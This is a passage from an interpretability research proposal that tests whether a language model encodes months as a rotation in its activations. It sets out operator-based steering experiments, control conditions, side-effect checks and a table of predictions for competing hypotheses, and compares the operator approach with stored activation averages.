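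After one step, the model should complete "Two months from January is" with April instead of March. After two steps it should answer May, and after one step back, February. After twelve steps it should answer March again. This last test is demanding because exp(12A) need not equal the identity. An error of 2 degrees per step adds up to 24 degrees over twelve steps, and neighbouring months are only 30 degrees apart.

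If months behave like weekdays, an operator that is several degrees off may still produce the right answer, so checking only the answers is too lenient a test. The test also has to measure how far the shifted activation is from the real one.

For comparison, the experiment should also include January's fixed vector, an unrestricted 4 × 4 matrix, a curve through the averages, and operators fitted to months in shuffled order, all in the same layer and four dimensions. A rotation of four random directions, scaled to change the activation by the same amount, would show the effect of any disturbance of that size.

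An operator that shifts the month should change little else. If the text reads "Maria signed the lease in January", the model should still be able to name the tenant after the shift. On pages that mention no month, the operator should barely change the prediction error. Vu and Nguyen reported a drop in benchmark scores for one small model, which is a reason to check for side effects at every angle used.

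The possible explanations predict different results:

| If the model has … | Swapping averages | Operator on a missing month | Operator for half a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous rotation | Changes the answer | Works about as well | Acts like the middle of a month |
| One rule for whole months | Changes the answer | Works about as well | Acts like one month or the other |
| Twelve unrelated positions | Changes the answer | Fails | Has no consistent effect |
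| A straight scale from January to December | Changes the answer | No better than a fixed vector, which fails only for December | Lands between two months on the scale |
| A ring that later layers ignore | Changes little | Fits the positions but changes little | Changes little |

The half step would be compared with activations for phrases such as "mid-January". The result could depend on the layer, as it did for weekdays, so the test should cover both an early and a late layer.

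This design learns one generator. Pairs that differ in several ways, for instance in the month, the year or both, would require a dictionary of generators. The algorithm would then have to discover separate generators for the month and the year from unlabelled pairs, which is harder and worth trying only if the single generator passes its test.

### Operators, curves and stored averages

The operator should have three advantages over stored averages: it needs fewer numbers, its steps combine, and it works from new starting points. In six dimensions, 150 stored averages take 900 numbers, while a generator, a starting point and a centre take 48. This saving matters little in practice, because 900 numbers are easy to store. The smaller count matters mainly because it makes the operator easier to refute.

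The operator has no advantage in composition either. Replacing January's average with February's and then February's with March's gives exactly the same change as replacing January's with March's directly. Changes between positions on a fitted curve add up in the same way.

The remaining possible advantage of an operator over a table of averages is reuse. The table has no entry for a value that nobody has measured, and using it requires knowing the starting value. An operator acts on the activation itself, so it would handle unmeasured values and unknown starting values, provided that the spacing is even and the centre is known. This could help a lot with numbers or the 365 dates of the year, but very little with the seven weekdays.

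However, curves and averages work for shapes that no generator can trace, and they can directly record uneven spacing, such as that of the years in GPT-2. Swapping averages also does not require knowing the centre.

Stored averages are therefore the better choice at present for someone who only wants to change a month in a running model. The operator is still worth testing because its success would support a stronger claim about the model. Character counts would be a harder test than months because they have 150 values in six dimensions. But the best-studied example is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose activations are not public, so most researchers would first have to find a similar curve in an open model.
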